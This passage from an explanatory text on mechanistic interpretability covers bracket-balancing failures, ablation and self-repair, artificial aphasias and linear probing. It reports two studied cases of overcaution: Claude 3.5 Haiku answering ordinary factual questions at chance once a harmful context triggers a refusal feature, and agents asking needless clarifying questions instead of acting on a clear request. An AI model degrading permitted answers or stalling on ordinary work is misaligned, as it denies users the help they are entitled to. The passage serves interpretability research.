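This repair does more than compensate, because it returns a specific neuron to its normal value without directly promoting the repeated word. But it acts in the middle of the causal chain, since the first attention layer still doesn't distinguish the repeated tokens from a first token and the patch only stops the next step. The evidence on outputs is also weaker than the evidence on activations, because it consists of examples rather than a success rate. Some words, such as "dust", don't create sinks in LLaMA 2 however often they occur. If sinks are the cause, the model should repeat those words without trouble, which would be easy to check.

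### Brackets that don't balance

In *Failure by Interference*, Rai, Miller and colleagues (2025) tested seven models of up to seven billion parameters on lines of code that needed one to four closing brackets. For example, `print(str(str(454` needs three. Every model's tokeniser has a single token for each number of closing brackets, so the model only has to pick the right one of four tokens. All seven models were almost perfect on lines that needed one or two brackets. On lines that needed four, the GPT-2 models scored 0% and Llama 2 7B scored 1%, while CodeLlama 7B scored 87%.

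GPT-2 XL also scored 0% on three brackets, so Rai and colleagues had no successful runs of the same kind to copy from. Instead, they compared the model's components with one another. They applied the logit lens to the output of every attention head, and of the neurons most relevant to brackets, to see which of the four tokens each one favoured. A head that always favours four brackets would get a perfect score on four-bracket lines but fail on the others, so they counted a component as reliable only if it reached 70% on more than one of the four tasks.

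Most components failed this test. In CodeLlama, 34 of the 1,024 heads reached 70% on at least one task, but only one did so on all four. That head was right almost every time, more often than the whole model. Many of the others raised the scores of right and wrong tokens together. One CodeLlama neuron, for example, raises the score of a single bracket when its activation is negative and the scores of both three and four brackets when it is positive, so it can't raise the score of four without raising that of three. Rai and colleagues conclude that the models do have sound mechanisms for this task and that errors occur when less reliable ones outweigh them. The failure would then be a case of information that the model uses but overrides.

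Their repair method, RASteer, follows from this idea. It ranks components by how many of the tasks they handle reliably, then by how selectively they promote the right token, and multiplies the outputs of the top-ranked ones by a constant between 1.1 and 2. Amplifying five heads took GPT-2 XL from 0% to 100% on three brackets, and amplifying ten brought it to about 100% on four. With up to 60 heads amplified, every model except GPT-2 small got close to 100% on every task. GPT-2 small still failed on four brackets. Performance on one and two brackets stayed near perfect, so RASteer wasn't simply pushing the models towards more brackets.

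The method helped less on other tasks. On HumanEval, a test of general programming ability, Llama 2 solved nine more of the 164 problems after the change, Pythia 6.9B solved one more, and CodeLlama solved one fewer. On simple arithmetic, Pythia's multiplication accuracy rose from 14% to 35%, but GPT-2 XL still got every addition and subtraction wrong.

RASteer is compensation almost by design. If the reliable components contribute 3 to the logit difference and the rest contribute −4, the model gets the answer wrong by 1. Multiplying the reliable part by 1.5 turns this into a win of 0.5, and the −4 is still there. The repair would work just as well if the −4 came from a single broken head, or from something that Rai and colleagues never examined. In Pythia, amplifying either of two sets of four heads with no head in common brought accuracy to about 100%, so neither set can be *the* location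 of the fault. (They had found one of the sets by patching, which often ranks heads differently from RASteer.)

RASteer does show that the right answer was available inside the network and only needed more weight. Turning down the unreliable components and checking whether the errors go away would help show that those components cause the errors. Rai and colleagues also acknowledge that the results may look better than they would on real code, because their training and test lines all follow the same template and differ only in the number.

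### Wrong answers under harm pressure

The third case has much better matched prompts. In *Circuits Updates* (2025), a team at Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku 129 factual questions with two possible answers each. The model got all of them right. When a sentence before the question suggested that the user would do something harmful with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1%. The team calls this harm pressure.

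On a two-choice question, 48.1% is about what random guessing would give. A model that consistently hid the right answer would score close to zero. So either the extra sentence makes the model's choice roughly random, or the model hides the right answer on about half of the questions and answers the rest normally.

The researchers considered three explanations. The first was that the harmful context changes which answer the model represents as true. They used a dictionary of features to test this and found that a feature that normally responds to correct answers was still more active on the right option in about 93% of cases, so the information about which answer was right was still present. The second was that the model selects the right option as usual and something near the end of the network flips it. If so, the attention heads that normally carry the letter of the chosen answer forward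 should still attend mainly to the right option, but they often attended more to the wrong one.

That left interference with the attention heads themselves. An attention score depends on the features at the position the head attends from and those at the position it attends to. Leaving out whatever the dictionary fails to capture, it is a sum over pairs of features:

$$s = \sum_{i,j} a_i\, b_j\, M_{ij},$$

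where $a_i$ is the strength of feature $i$ at the first position, $b_j$ is the strength of feature $j$ at the second, and the head's weights determine $M_{ij}$. A negative $M_{ij}$ means that the two features together turn the head's attention away. The researchers found one such pair. A "refuse-and-redirect" feature, which is active when the model turns down a harmful request and offers an alternative, combined with a "harm detection" feature to lower the score. The value for this pair was 3.4 standard deviations below the average for 1,000 random pairs. The refusal feature had almost no interaction with the feature for correct answers, so the effect depends on how harmful an option looks, not on whether it is right.

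Steering against the refusal feature brought accuracy back to 93%. Steering only the query side of the heads, in some of the middle layers, was enough, and it shifted their attention back towards the right option. This is fairly good evidence that the refusal feature causes the failure, because the steering acts on something the harmful sentence introduces, at the point where the comparison had suggested a problem, and the heads' attention recovers along with the answer.

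In a second experiment on the same system, reducing the harm feature on the right option did not reliably help. Increasing it on the *wrong* option raised accuracy to 81%, presumably because both options then looked harmful and the penalties partly cancelled out. This improvement is an example of compensation, and it does not show that the failure came from the wrong option looking too harmless.

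The explanation is still incomplete. The parts of the activations that the dictionary leaves out also interact with the refusal feature, and the researchers don't yet know how. A useful test would be to add the feature to questions without any harmful context and see whether accuracy falls to around 50%. Harm pressure has no effect on the base model, before chat training, but it isn't known where the mechanism came from. Anthropic asks readers to treat the note like preliminary results from a colleague at a lab meeting.

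### Web agents that invent buttons

All three of these failures happen on prompts that researchers can control. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (Aghzal, Geva and colleagues, 2026) tries the same kind of analysis on an agent that browses live websites. At each step, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct received a task, a description of the page, its recent actions and a list of every action available next. Over 300 episodes, 32.6% of its 2,071 actions were not on the list. For example, when asked to find a 2022 Tesla Model 3 on a car dealer's site, it tried to type into a search box that the list didn't contain.

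The logit lens showed failed runs settling, in the last several layers, on words like "Search", "Find" and "Explore", which would make sense on many websites but not on the current page. A plausible explanation is that the model settles on a general strategy without checking it against the list.

Patching was much less informative. Valid and invented actions came from different pages, tasks and histories, so they didn't form matched pairs. Aghzal and colleagues tried to make pairs by deleting the action the agent had correctly chosen and running the step again. The agent invented an action in only 38% of these cases. At the next step, the agent chose the same action in the original and altered runs 28% of the time, and the two runs were often on quite different pages, so there was little point in copying activations between them.

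The researchers used noise instead. They took cases in which the agent had wrongly produced "Search", added noise to one part of the prompt and then restored activations from the original run. Because the original run is the failure here, a successful patch brings the mistake back. With noise on the list of actions, the probability of "Search" was 0.33, compared with 0.67 or more when the noise was on the task description or the start of the answer. The list clearly matters, although it may also be much longer than the other parts and so receive more noise. Restoring the residual stream then raised the probability by at most 0.36, but this peak was in the last of the model's 28 layers, apparently at the position where the model produces the word. Recovery there is trivial because the patch directly supplies the answer. Restoring attention or MLP outputs alone raised the probability by at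 most 0.08.

The relevant part of the prompt varied from step to step. In about half of the valid steps, the agent had already used the same page element earlier. Noise on the list then made little difference because the agent could copy the element from its history, so either the list or the history was enough.

Changing individual components worked little better. The best of several dozen combinations tripled the output of every head in layer 22 and halved that of three MLP blocks. It fixed 8.9% of the invented actions but broke 2.4% of the valid ones. Breaking a model is easy, and it helps explain a failure only if it reproduces that failure. Some interventions made valid actions fail, but in a different way. For example, amplifying one MLP block tenfold turned a real page element into a meaningless string of zeros, rather than a sensible request for a search box that isn't there.

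The most effective repair used a linear probe that distinguished invented actions from valid ones. Pushing the activations at layer 17 towards the valid side fixed 85% of the failures and broke 7% of the valid actions. This was the best result from 30 combinations of layer, position and strength, so the 85% is probably slightly too high. The push fixed only 58% when the researchers presented the same actions as a numbered list instead of in the JSON data format, so its effect depends partly on the format. The repair is useful, but it doesn't explain why the model invented actions instead of using the listed ones.

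Controlled comparisons may be possible even with agents if the task is small enough. *Human Interventions as Labels* (Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe, 2026) uses a task in which the agent sees three items and a request such as "ship the draft addressed to Sam". The agent should act if only one item fits, but many models still ask which draft the user means. In five model families that sometimes asked and sometimes acted, Zavattari and colleagues found a direction in the activations that separated the two cases. Changing the activation along that direction at a single token turned 72 to 100% of the needless questions into correct actions on new examples. Random directions changed at most one case in any family.

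To get these results, Zavattari and colleagues had to push the activation well past its average value in runs where the model acted. Setting it to that average, which is much closer to what patching does, fixed 75% of the needless questions in Phi-4 but only 12 to 20% in the other four families. In those four, the larger push probably overpowers much of whatever makes the model ask, instead of removing it.

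## What does removing a component show about its role?

Activation patching requires a matched run to copy activations from, which wasn't available for the web agents. Ablation, which overwrites a component's output with a replacement value, doesn't require one. What it shows about the component's role depends on the replacement value and on how the rest of the network changes in response.

### Four replacement values

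There is no neutral way to remove part of a network, because the later layers have to receive something in its place. Researchers can answer a different question with each of the four usual replacements.

| Method | Replacement value | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | Zero | Does the model need any output from this component? |
| Mean ablation | The component's average output over a set of inputs | Does the model need the part of the output that varies across those inputs? |
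| Resample ablation | The component's output on another input, drawn at random | Does the model need the output that belongs to this input, or will another real one do? |
| Optimal ablation | A learned constant that disturbs the model's predictions as little as possible | How well could the model do if this component carried no information about the input? |

Suppose a neuron's activation is 11 when a sentence repeats a name and 9 when it doesn't. Zero ablation removes the difference between the two cases, but it also removes the baseline of about 10 that later layers may rely on. If half the sentences repeat a name, mean ablation sets the neuron to 10 and removes only the difference. Resample ablation sets it to 11 or 9 at random, so about half the time nothing changes. Optimal ablation may also set it near 10, or to another value that later layers handle better.

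The choice of inputs to average over also matters. In their IOI experiments, Wang and colleagues averaged each head's output over sentences with three different names, such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Anna gave a drink to". Every IOI sentence repeats a name, so an average over IOI sentences would still have given later heads the information that a name was repeated, which was part of what the ablation was meant to remove.

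In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson distinguish two ways that replacing a component's value can do damage. The replacement deletes the information in the original value, which is the effect a researcher wants to measure. It can also insert false information, which they call spoofing. Later layers may then process the input as if it were a different one, or receive a combination of activations that no input produces. Optimal ablation minimizes spoofing by using the constant that does the least damage on average. No other replacement that ignores the input can do less, because the expected damage from a random replacement is an average over the constants it might draw, and none of those does less damage than the best constant.

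Li and Janson ablated the attention heads and MLP blocks of GPT-2 small one at a time on the IOI task and measured how far the predictions moved from those of the intact model. For the median component, mean ablation did about three times as much damage as optimal ablation, resample ablation nearly six times as much, and zero ablation nine times as much. By this measure, almost 90% of the damage from zeroing a typical component came from spoofing.

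Optimal ablation needs care on prompts where the model already fails, because the learned constant is meant to preserve the intact model's predictions, and those predictions are wrong. If the error disappears anyway, that is good evidence that it depended on the component. A researcher could instead train the constant to produce the correct answers, but the ablation would then be a trained repair, and Wang and Veitch found that such repairs often work just as well at randomly chosen heads.

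Researchers can apply the same replacements to a single direction in the residual stream, such as one found with a probe, or to everything outside a proposed circuit.

### When zero and mean ablation disagree

In a case from May 2026, the replacement value determined which attention head appeared to matter. The model was Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google, and the aim was to find which head drives a sparse-autoencoder feature that responds when a phrase occurs for the second time. The inputs were 2,000 sequences of the form "A B … A", which the model should continue with "B". Ablating heads in layer 12 one at a time changed the feature's activation by these amounts:

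| Head | Zero ablation | Mean ablation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −57% | +7% |
| 0 | −19% | +4% |
| 6 | −12% | +1% |
| 2 | About 0 | +14% |

With zero ablation, head 3 looks like the main source of the feature. With mean ablation, removing head 3 makes the feature slightly stronger. The largest change instead comes from removing head 2, which had no effect under zero ablation.

Mean ablation avoids setting head 3's output to exactly zero, which the model probably never encountered in training. But the average came from the same 2,000 sequences, all of which contain a repetition. If head 3 outputs the same "this is a repeat" signal on all of them, the average preserves that signal and the feature stays active. Head 3 might instead supply a background level unrelated to repetition. Averaging over sequences without repeats would help distinguish these possibilities. The results do show that the feature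 depends on something head 3 outputs, and that an average over sequences with repeats can supply it.

### Why GPT-2 small survives the loss of its name movers

Removing an important component may have little effect, even with a sensible replacement. The best-known example comes from the IOI circuit, in which several types of head work together. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", some heads detect at the second "John" that the name has appeared before. S-inhibition heads (the S stands for "subject") carry this information to the last position, where it steers the name movers away from "John". The name movers attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output. GPT-2 small has three name movers and two negative name movers, which attend to names in the same way but lower their scores, including that of "Mary". Wang and colleagues speculate that this hedging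 stops the model from being too confident when it is wrong.

Ablating all three name movers at once reduced the logit difference by only 5%. Repeating the search in the damaged model revealed other heads that now copied the name to the output. The eight strongest are called "backup name movers". In the intact model, four of the eight already behaved much like name movers. The others were more varied, and one of them mostly copied the wrong name.

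This is an example of self-repair, in which a behaviour partly survives an ablation because the contributions of other components change. Self-repair can make an ablation experiment badly misleading. Someone who began by removing the three name movers would have seen the 5% drop and concluded that these heads hardly matter, although in the intact model they contribute more directly to the right name than any other heads.

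It is not obvious why a network would have backup heads, since none are removed in ordinary use. Wang and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that the cause is dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of the network and so trains it not to depend on any single part.

Some self-repair doesn't require backups. Before the output layer, the model rescales the residual stream to a standard size. Removing a component with a large output usually makes the stream smaller, so the rescaling enlarges everything that remains, including any other contributions to the right answer. Cody Rushing and Neel Nanda attributed part of self-repair to this effect. They attributed another part to a small number of late MLP neurons that normally counteract an earlier head and do so less once it is removed. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) describes their study as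 the most systematic on the subject and reports its conclusion that self-repair is noisy and unlikely to have a single mechanism.

### Ablation as a dose

Ahmad and colleagues argue that self-repair has a single explanation. In their view, the components that seem to compensate for an ablation were already responding to the removed component and continue to respond in the same way.

Researchers tested four chat models of seven to nine billion parameters on statements that the models had to judge true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed in one detail. In each model, they found one or two neurons that accounted for slightly more than half of the model's preference for the right verdict. They then varied the activation of these core neurons in steps instead of only removing it.

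Suppose a core neuron has activation $a$ on a prompt and $a'$ on its partner. The midpoint and the contrast are

$$m = \frac{a + a'}{2}, \qquad \Delta = a' - a.$$

If a researcher sets the neuron to some value $v$, the dose is

$$\lambda = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}.$$

A dose of +1 leaves the neuron unchanged, a dose of 0 removes the signal that distinguishes the two prompts, and a dose of −1 gives the neuron its value from the partner prompt. For example, if the activation is 4 on a prompt and 2 on its partner, then $m = 3$ and $\Delta = -2$. For the partner prompt, the two activations swap, so $\Delta = 2$.

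| Value given to the neuron | Dose on the prompt | Dose on its partner |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | +1 | −1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | −1 | +1 |
| 0 | −3 | +3 |

Setting a neuron to zero removes its signal only if its midpoint is zero. This neuron's midpoint is 3, so the signal disappears when the neuron is set to 3. Setting it to 0 gives a dose of −3, well beyond the natural range of −1 to +1. Zero ablation therefore makes the signal three times as strong on both prompts and also reverses it on the first.

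Mean ablation has a milder version of this problem. With equal numbers of true and false statements, its dose is close to 0 on average, but it can be very large for a pair with a small contrast. If the activations are 3.1 and 2.9 and the overall mean is 3.5, the dose on the first prompt is +5. Mean-ablating one of GPT-2 small's name movers pushed 40% of the IOI prompt pairs outside the natural range, compared with 8% for another. With resample ablation, the dose is often near +1 or −1, depending on whether the donor is of the same type, so the ablation either does very little or swaps the signal.

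The second part of the account concerns later units in the network. Ahmad and colleagues propose that a unit's contribution to the right verdict is

$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda.$$

Here "own" is the part of the contribution that doesn't depend on the core neurons, and $\gamma$ measures how strongly the unit responds to them. A unit with a negative $\gamma$ works against the core neurons' signal and is called a counterweight, while a unit with a positive $\gamma$ passes the signal on and is called a relay.

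In Gemma 2 9B, for example, one late neuron has an "own" value of about −0.33 on true statements and a $\gamma$ of about −0.73. In the intact model, it lowers the score of the right verdict relative to the wrong one by 1.06. At dose 0 it lowers it by 0.33, and at dose −1 it raises it by 0.40. The neuron follows the same rule in all three cases. Its contribution rises by 0.73 between the intact model and dose 0 because it lowers the right verdict's relative score by less. A researcher who compared only those two cases might well mistake the neuron for a backup.

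Ahmad and colleagues found that the relationship between dose and a unit's contribution looked much more like a straight line than like a backup switching on. If a backup switched on only after the core signal was lost, its contribution would stay flat over some range of doses and then rise. Of 81 units that the core neurons could affect, 68 had a slope that differed reliably from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights. Lines fitted at doses of +1, 0 and −1 predicted 65 to 91% of the variation in contributions at +½ and −½, depending on the model. The rescaling effect explained at most 4.5% of the changes they checked.

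The account also held up fairly well on IOI. Ahmad and colleagues varied two of the three name movers and measured the ten later heads in the circuit. Seven followed the rule, and all seven were counterweights. A negative name mover had the largest slope, −0.89, more than twice the other six combined. Five of those six heads are backup name movers. Much of the apparent repair may therefore come from a head suppressing the correct name less than usual.

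### How far the dose account goes

The figure of 68 out of 81 shows that most of these units respond to the core neurons, but it doesn't show that a straight line best describes their response. A curve through the same three points predicted the half doses with about a sixth of the line's squared error, although the curvature was small. The half doses also lie between the fitted ones, so the test provides little evidence about larger doses. Beyond −1, the response levels off and the linear rule fails, so the rule doesn't cover the zero ablation in the worked example.

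The experiment also differs from ordinary ablation. When Ahmad and colleagues measured a later unit, they gave the core neurons mirrored doses on the two prompts of a pair, for example −½ on each prompt's own scale. An ordinary ablation sets the neuron to the same value on both prompts, which produces doses of opposite sign, as in the table above. In an appendix, they work out that under their linear model the two $\gamma$ terms then cancel, so the measured contribution is just "own", whatever value the researcher chose. A counterweight still appears to help more than it did in the intact model, which fits the account, but the formula with $\lambda$ can't be used unchanged to predict the contribution after zero ablation.

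The evidence also comes mostly from one true-or-false task, and from units chosen because their output vectors promote or suppress words such as "true" and "wrong". Counterweights may be less common among other units. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that some components may be inactive until an ablation activates them, and their experiments don't rule this out. Standing opposition seems to explain much of the self-repair in the cases they tested, but the earlier view that self-repair has several causes could still be right for networks in general.

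### Causing failures by damage

Ablation can also be used to make a model fail. Neurologists have learned a great deal about language from aphasias, language impairments caused by brain damage, because damage in different places causes different symptoms. Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, tried this approach on five models of about one billion parameters. They chose one weight matrix in one layer, set a quarter, half, three quarters or all of its entries to zero, and had the damaged model answer 20 prompts from a test for aphasia. They used another language model to check the answers for symptoms such as unclear meaning, repetition and drifting off topic. They repeated this for seven kinds of matrix at every layer and collected 112,426 answers.

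Damage to MLP blocks caused at least one symptom in 59.4% of answers, compared with 56.8% for damage to attention. The kinds of symptoms differed somewhat more, with MLP damage leading to more vague, formulaic or off-topic text and attention damage disproportionately affecting fluency and what the test classes as phonology. These differences were reliable but small. The largest shift for MLP damage, in the rate of unclear meaning, was 2.2 percentage points from the average over all damaged models. Damage to early layers was linked more to problems of grammar and meaning, and damage to late-middle layers more to problems of fluency and phonology.

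The pattern of symptoms mostly differed from that of people with aphasia, although damaging some components produced symptoms closer to some human diagnoses than to others. Roll and colleagues conclude that aphasia symptoms probably depend on how a particular system learns and processes language, rather than arising in any damaged language system.

#### What a double dissociation proves

Studies of brain damage often look for a double dissociation, in which damage in one place impairs one ability and spares another, while damage elsewhere does the reverse. Suppose that removing head A lowers a model's accuracy at counting from 95% to 40% and leaves its spelling at 95%. Head A may be specific to counting, or counting may just be more fragile, so that any moderate damage would affect it first. But if removing head B lowers spelling to 40% and leaves counting at 95%, fragility alone can't explain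 both results. If both abilities depended on one general resource, the ablation that removed more of it would harm both abilities at least as much as the other ablation did.

A double dissociation shows that the two kinds of damage differ in more than their severity, but it doesn't prove that the network has a separate module for each ability. Roll and colleagues cite a 1993 study by Plaut and Shallice in which damage of varying severity produced such crossed deficits in networks without separate modules.

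By this standard, the artificial aphasias differ mostly in degree, because both types of damage produced both groups of symptoms. The contrast was sharper in a 7-billion-parameter model, where zeroing a quarter of the entries in one kind of MLP matrix across several layers caused repetition loops in 41% of answers, compared with 2% for one kind of attention matrix. But this is a single dissociation, so the MLP matrix may just be more fragile. Ruling this out would require a symptom that the attention damage causes and the MLP damage doesn't.

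#### Unnatural activations

In all of these experiments, the damaged network computes activations that it never encountered in training, so its behaviour may reveal more about how it handles unfamiliar activations than about what the missing part did. Roll and colleagues accept this objection and describe their lesions as a stress test rather than a measure of a component's normal function.

They also repeated the analysis with the weights set to their average instead of zero and got similar results. This is probably a weak check, because weights in trained networks tend to average close to zero, so the two kinds of damage may be almost the same. It also differs from the mean ablation in the table of methods, which uses a component's average output over real inputs. That average can be far from zero.

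The objection applies to some extent to every replacement. An average of the outputs for "Mary", "John" and "Anna" may not resemble the output for any name. Resample ablation uses a real output, but that output may conflict with what the rest of the network has computed about the sentence. Even an optimal constant can be a value the component never produces. A result is therefore more convincing if it holds across several replacements, and if smaller changes in the component's output cause proportionally smaller changes in the answer. A sudden collapse at one extreme value is weaker evidence about normal function than a steady change within the natural range.

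### How many neurons a mistake takes

Making a model get one particular fact wrong is harder than damaging it in general. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (November 2026), Shone and Dunlap found that causing such a specific error usually requires changing many neurons. These neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact, although researchers had long seen the number involved as a reason not to study single neurons, since a fact spread over many of them seemed likely to be unreadable. For example, one neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct adds "John" to the output both for the writer of the fourth Gospel and for a password-cracking program called John the Ripper.

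The finding limits what ablating one neuron can show. If the model still recalls a fact after a neuron is removed, that neuron may still have contributed to recalling it before, because the remaining neurons were enough on their own. If a researcher finds a set of neurons whose removal causes the mistake, the model may also store the fact elsewhere. The neuron that adds "John" also serves at least two unrelated facts, so changing it to remove one fact may damage another.

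Most neurons contribute little to any single token. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that sends each token through only some of its MLP blocks, called experts. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations in the chosen experts to zero raised the model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, by only 2.9%.

This doesn't mean the model could do without 92.2% of its neurons. The selection was redone each time, so a neuron that is weak on one token may be among the strongest on another. Weak activations are also already close to zero, so zeroing them changes little. And average loss could rise only slightly even if the model could no longer recall particular facts, provided those facts rarely come up in the test text.

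inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a reply posted under a pseudonym, repeated the measurement on 23 open models. With the same 2.9% limit on the rise in loss, the smallest Gemma 3 model had to keep 37.9% of its neurons on each token and the largest only 21.5%. But the largest model has so many more neurons that the number it needed was about twenty times as high. If a single answer depends on more neurons as models grow, finding the one neuron behind a mistake is likely to get harder, and there may often be no such neuron.

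### What follows from a large effect, or from none

A large effect from removing a component shows that the model's answer depended on the difference between the component's normal output and the replacement, at least on the inputs tested, but it doesn't show that the component performs the task. In GPT-2 small, the first MLP block was the only one whose removal by itself seriously harmed performance on IOI. That block may do something specific to names, but it could equally do early processing that almost every task needs. Testing the damaged model on unrelated tasks would help decide, because if performance drops on all of them, the ablation has revealed little about IOI.

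If removing a component still has a large effect under optimal ablation, the rest of the model, as it stands, needs information about the input that the component carries, because no constant would have worked much better in its place. The component may still only pass that information along from an earlier layer.

If removing a component has no effect, this shows only that the rest of the network can produce the same answer with whatever replaced the component's output. Wang and colleagues could remove any one MLP block after the first from GPT-2 small and the model still did well on IOI, but when they removed all of those blocks together, it could no longer do the task. Someone who had tested the blocks only one at a time might have concluded that those after the first play no part in the task.

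When removing a component changes little, researchers can test whether other components compensated. If the component's own term in the intact model's logit difference is large, they probably did. Researchers can also hold the later components at their original values during the ablation, which prevents compensation, or remove the component together with its suspected backups. They need to check averages too, because a component that helps on half of the prompts and hurts on the other half can have an average effect of zero.

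The same limits apply when the model starts out with a wrong answer. If an ablation corrects the answer, the component's normal output contributed to the error, unless the replacement output supplies the right answer. For example, an average over prompts that all have the answer "10" might supply "10".

If the ablation doesn't correct the answer, the component may still be one of the causes. A second component may push towards the same wrong answer, and self-repair can preserve wrong answers as well as right ones. According to work by McDougall and colleagues that Ahmad and colleagues cite, one head in GPT-2 small lowers the score of whatever token the model is about to predict. When the model is about to give a wrong answer, that head will tend to lower the wrong answer's score. Removing a component that promotes the wrong answer also weakens this suppression, so the model may still give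 the wrong answer.

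## Does a model use what a linear probe can read from it?

Ablation can show that a model's answer depends on a component without showing what information the component carries. A linear probe can find information in the activations even if the model never uses that information.

### Training a probe

Suppose a researcher wants to know where a model represents whether a statement is true. The usual procedure is:

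1. Collect a few thousand statements and label each one true or false.
2. Run the model on each statement and save the residual stream after every layer, often at the last token. The model's weights stay fixed throughout.
3. For each layer, fit a separate probe on about 80% of the statements.
4. Test each probe on the other 20%.

For a yes-or-no property, the probe at layer $\ell$ computes

$$P(\text{true} \mid h_\ell) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w_\ell \cdot h_\ell + b_\ell)}},$$

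where $h_\ell$ is the activation and fitting chooses $w_\ell$ and $b_\ell$. The vector $w_\ell$ is the probe's direction. If the property is a number, such as a year, the prediction is simply $w_\ell \cdot h_\ell + b_\ell$.

A probe has to be tested on held-out data because an activation has hundreds or thousands of entries, enough to fit a lot of noise. In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) trained a probe to read people's birth years from Llama 2 7B. It explained about 95% of the variation among the people it was fitted on, but only about 62% among new people. Related examples also have to stay on the same side of the split. In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) labelled every position in a sequence, so neighbouring positions could easily have been split between the training and test sets. Jiang avoided this by assigning whole sequences to one set or the other.

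A probe's accuracy should also be compared with the accuracy of always choosing the most common label. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) trained probes to read several linguistic properties from BERT, a Google model that predicts missing words. The probe that identified names of people, places and so on was right for 94% of words, but always choosing the most common label would have scored 86%. The probe that identified where phrases start scored only 85%, but its baseline was 59%, so it learned more from the activations.

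A probe can also beat the baseline by memorising. Activations usually reveal which word the model is reading, so a probe can learn that "dog" is a noun even if the model doesn't represent nouns as a group. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) checks for this by giving each word a random label that stays the same wherever the word occurs, and training a second probe to predict these labels. A probe can solve this control task only by memorising. The first probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus the second probe's accuracy on the control task. Linear probes were more selective than small neural networks that identified parts of speech with similar accuracy.

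The right control depends on which shortcut is available to the probe. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning will recover the right answer when patched into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well from position alone. To rule this out, the control shuffles the labels among activations at the same position. The real probes outperformed it by an average AUROC difference of 0.28 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 in Qwen 2.5 7B. AUROC is the probability that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect).

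### Why a readable property may go unused

None of these checks involves the model's output. A probe can give weight to any direction in the residual stream that helps predict the label, including directions that later layers barely respond to. The probe may even pick up a different property from the one it was trained to predict. Barez and colleagues give the example of word frequency, which is correlated with part of speech.

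Emneby and colleagues found a less obvious cause in the fitting itself. They split the activations into uncorrelated directions and worked out how much weight a regression probe gives to each:

$$w = \frac{\mathrm{cov}}{\sigma^2 + \lambda/n}.$$

Here $\mathrm{cov}$ is the direction's covariance with the property, $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the activations along it, and $n$ is the number of examples. Ordinary regression sets $\lambda$ to 0, while ridge regression uses a positive $\lambda$ to penalise large weights.

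For example, one direction might have variance 4 and covariance 1 with the property, and another might have variance 0.0001 and covariance 0.001. Ordinary regression gives the first a weight of 0.25 and the second a weight of 10, although the activations hardly vary along the second and it is only weakly correlated with the property. Ridge regression with $\lambda/n = 0.01$ keeps the first weight at about 0.25 and reduces the second to about 0.1.

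To test whether Llama uses a direction $v$, Emneby and colleagues took the activations for two people and replaced the first person's value along $v$ with the second's:

$$a' = a_{\text{first}} + (v \cdot a_{\text{second}} - v \cdot a_{\text{first}})\,v.$$

If the model reads birth years from $v$, the swap should move its predicted decade for the first person towards the second person's. For reference, another direction was trained to make the swap work as well as possible, regardless of how well it predicted the year.

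| Direction | Squared error in reading the year | Squared error after the swap, in decades | Variance along the direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | 0.07 | 13.7 | 0.02 |
| Ridge regression | 0.25 | 7.1 | 3.8 |
| Trained on the swap | 0.69 | 6.4 | 8.3 |

The probe that was most accurate on its training data had no effect, leaving the squared error at 13.7, the same as without a swap. The ridge probe roughly halved that error. Its predictions typically missed the second person's decade by 2.7 decades instead of 3.7, so even the better directions give only partial control.

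For Llama, the held-out test had already shown that the ordinary probe was unreliable. But in a small transformer trained on sequences from a simple random process, the ordinary probe's error on new sequences was about a tenth of the ridge probe's, and steering with it still did almost nothing. A probe can therefore generalise very well along a direction that the model does not use.

Ridge regression also doesn't guarantee that a probe finds something the model uses. Emneby and colleagues chose the penalty strength $\lambda$ that made the interventions work best, so they needed causal evidence as well as the penalty to get good probes.

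### Deleting the probe's direction

The usual way to test whether a model uses what a probe reads is to delete the probe's direction and run the rest of the network. With $w$ scaled to length 1, the new activation is

$$h' = h - (h \cdot w)\,w.$$

This removes the part of $h$ that lies along $w$ and leaves the perpendicular part unchanged. Researchers often take a large drop in accuracy as evidence that the model depends on the property, and no drop as evidence that it doesn't, but both conclusions assume that the property is no longer in $h$.

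Jiang gives a two-coordinate example in which deleting a probe's direction $w$ from an activation $h$ doesn't remove the property the probe reads. Suppose the property $y$ is 0 or 1 and the activation stores it twice, so $h = (y, y)$. If the probe uses only the first coordinate, then $w = (1, 0)$ and the deletion gives $h' = (0, y)$. The old probe no longer works, but a new one can read $y$ perfectly from the second coordinate.

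The model's accuracy now depends on which copy of $y$ its later layers read. Accuracy collapses if they read the first coordinate, even though $y$ is still available, and stays the same if they read the second, even though the model may depend entirely on $y$.

The example wouldn't work if the probe had weighted both coordinates equally, because deleting that direction would leave $(0, 0)$. In general, let $\delta$ be the difference between the average activation when $y = 1$ and the average when $y = 0$. After the deletion, the difference is

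$$\delta' = \delta - (\delta \cdot w)\,w.$$

This is zero only if $w$ points exactly along $\delta$. A fitted probe usually doesn't, because it also tilts away from noisy directions. A new probe can then read whatever remains of $\delta$.

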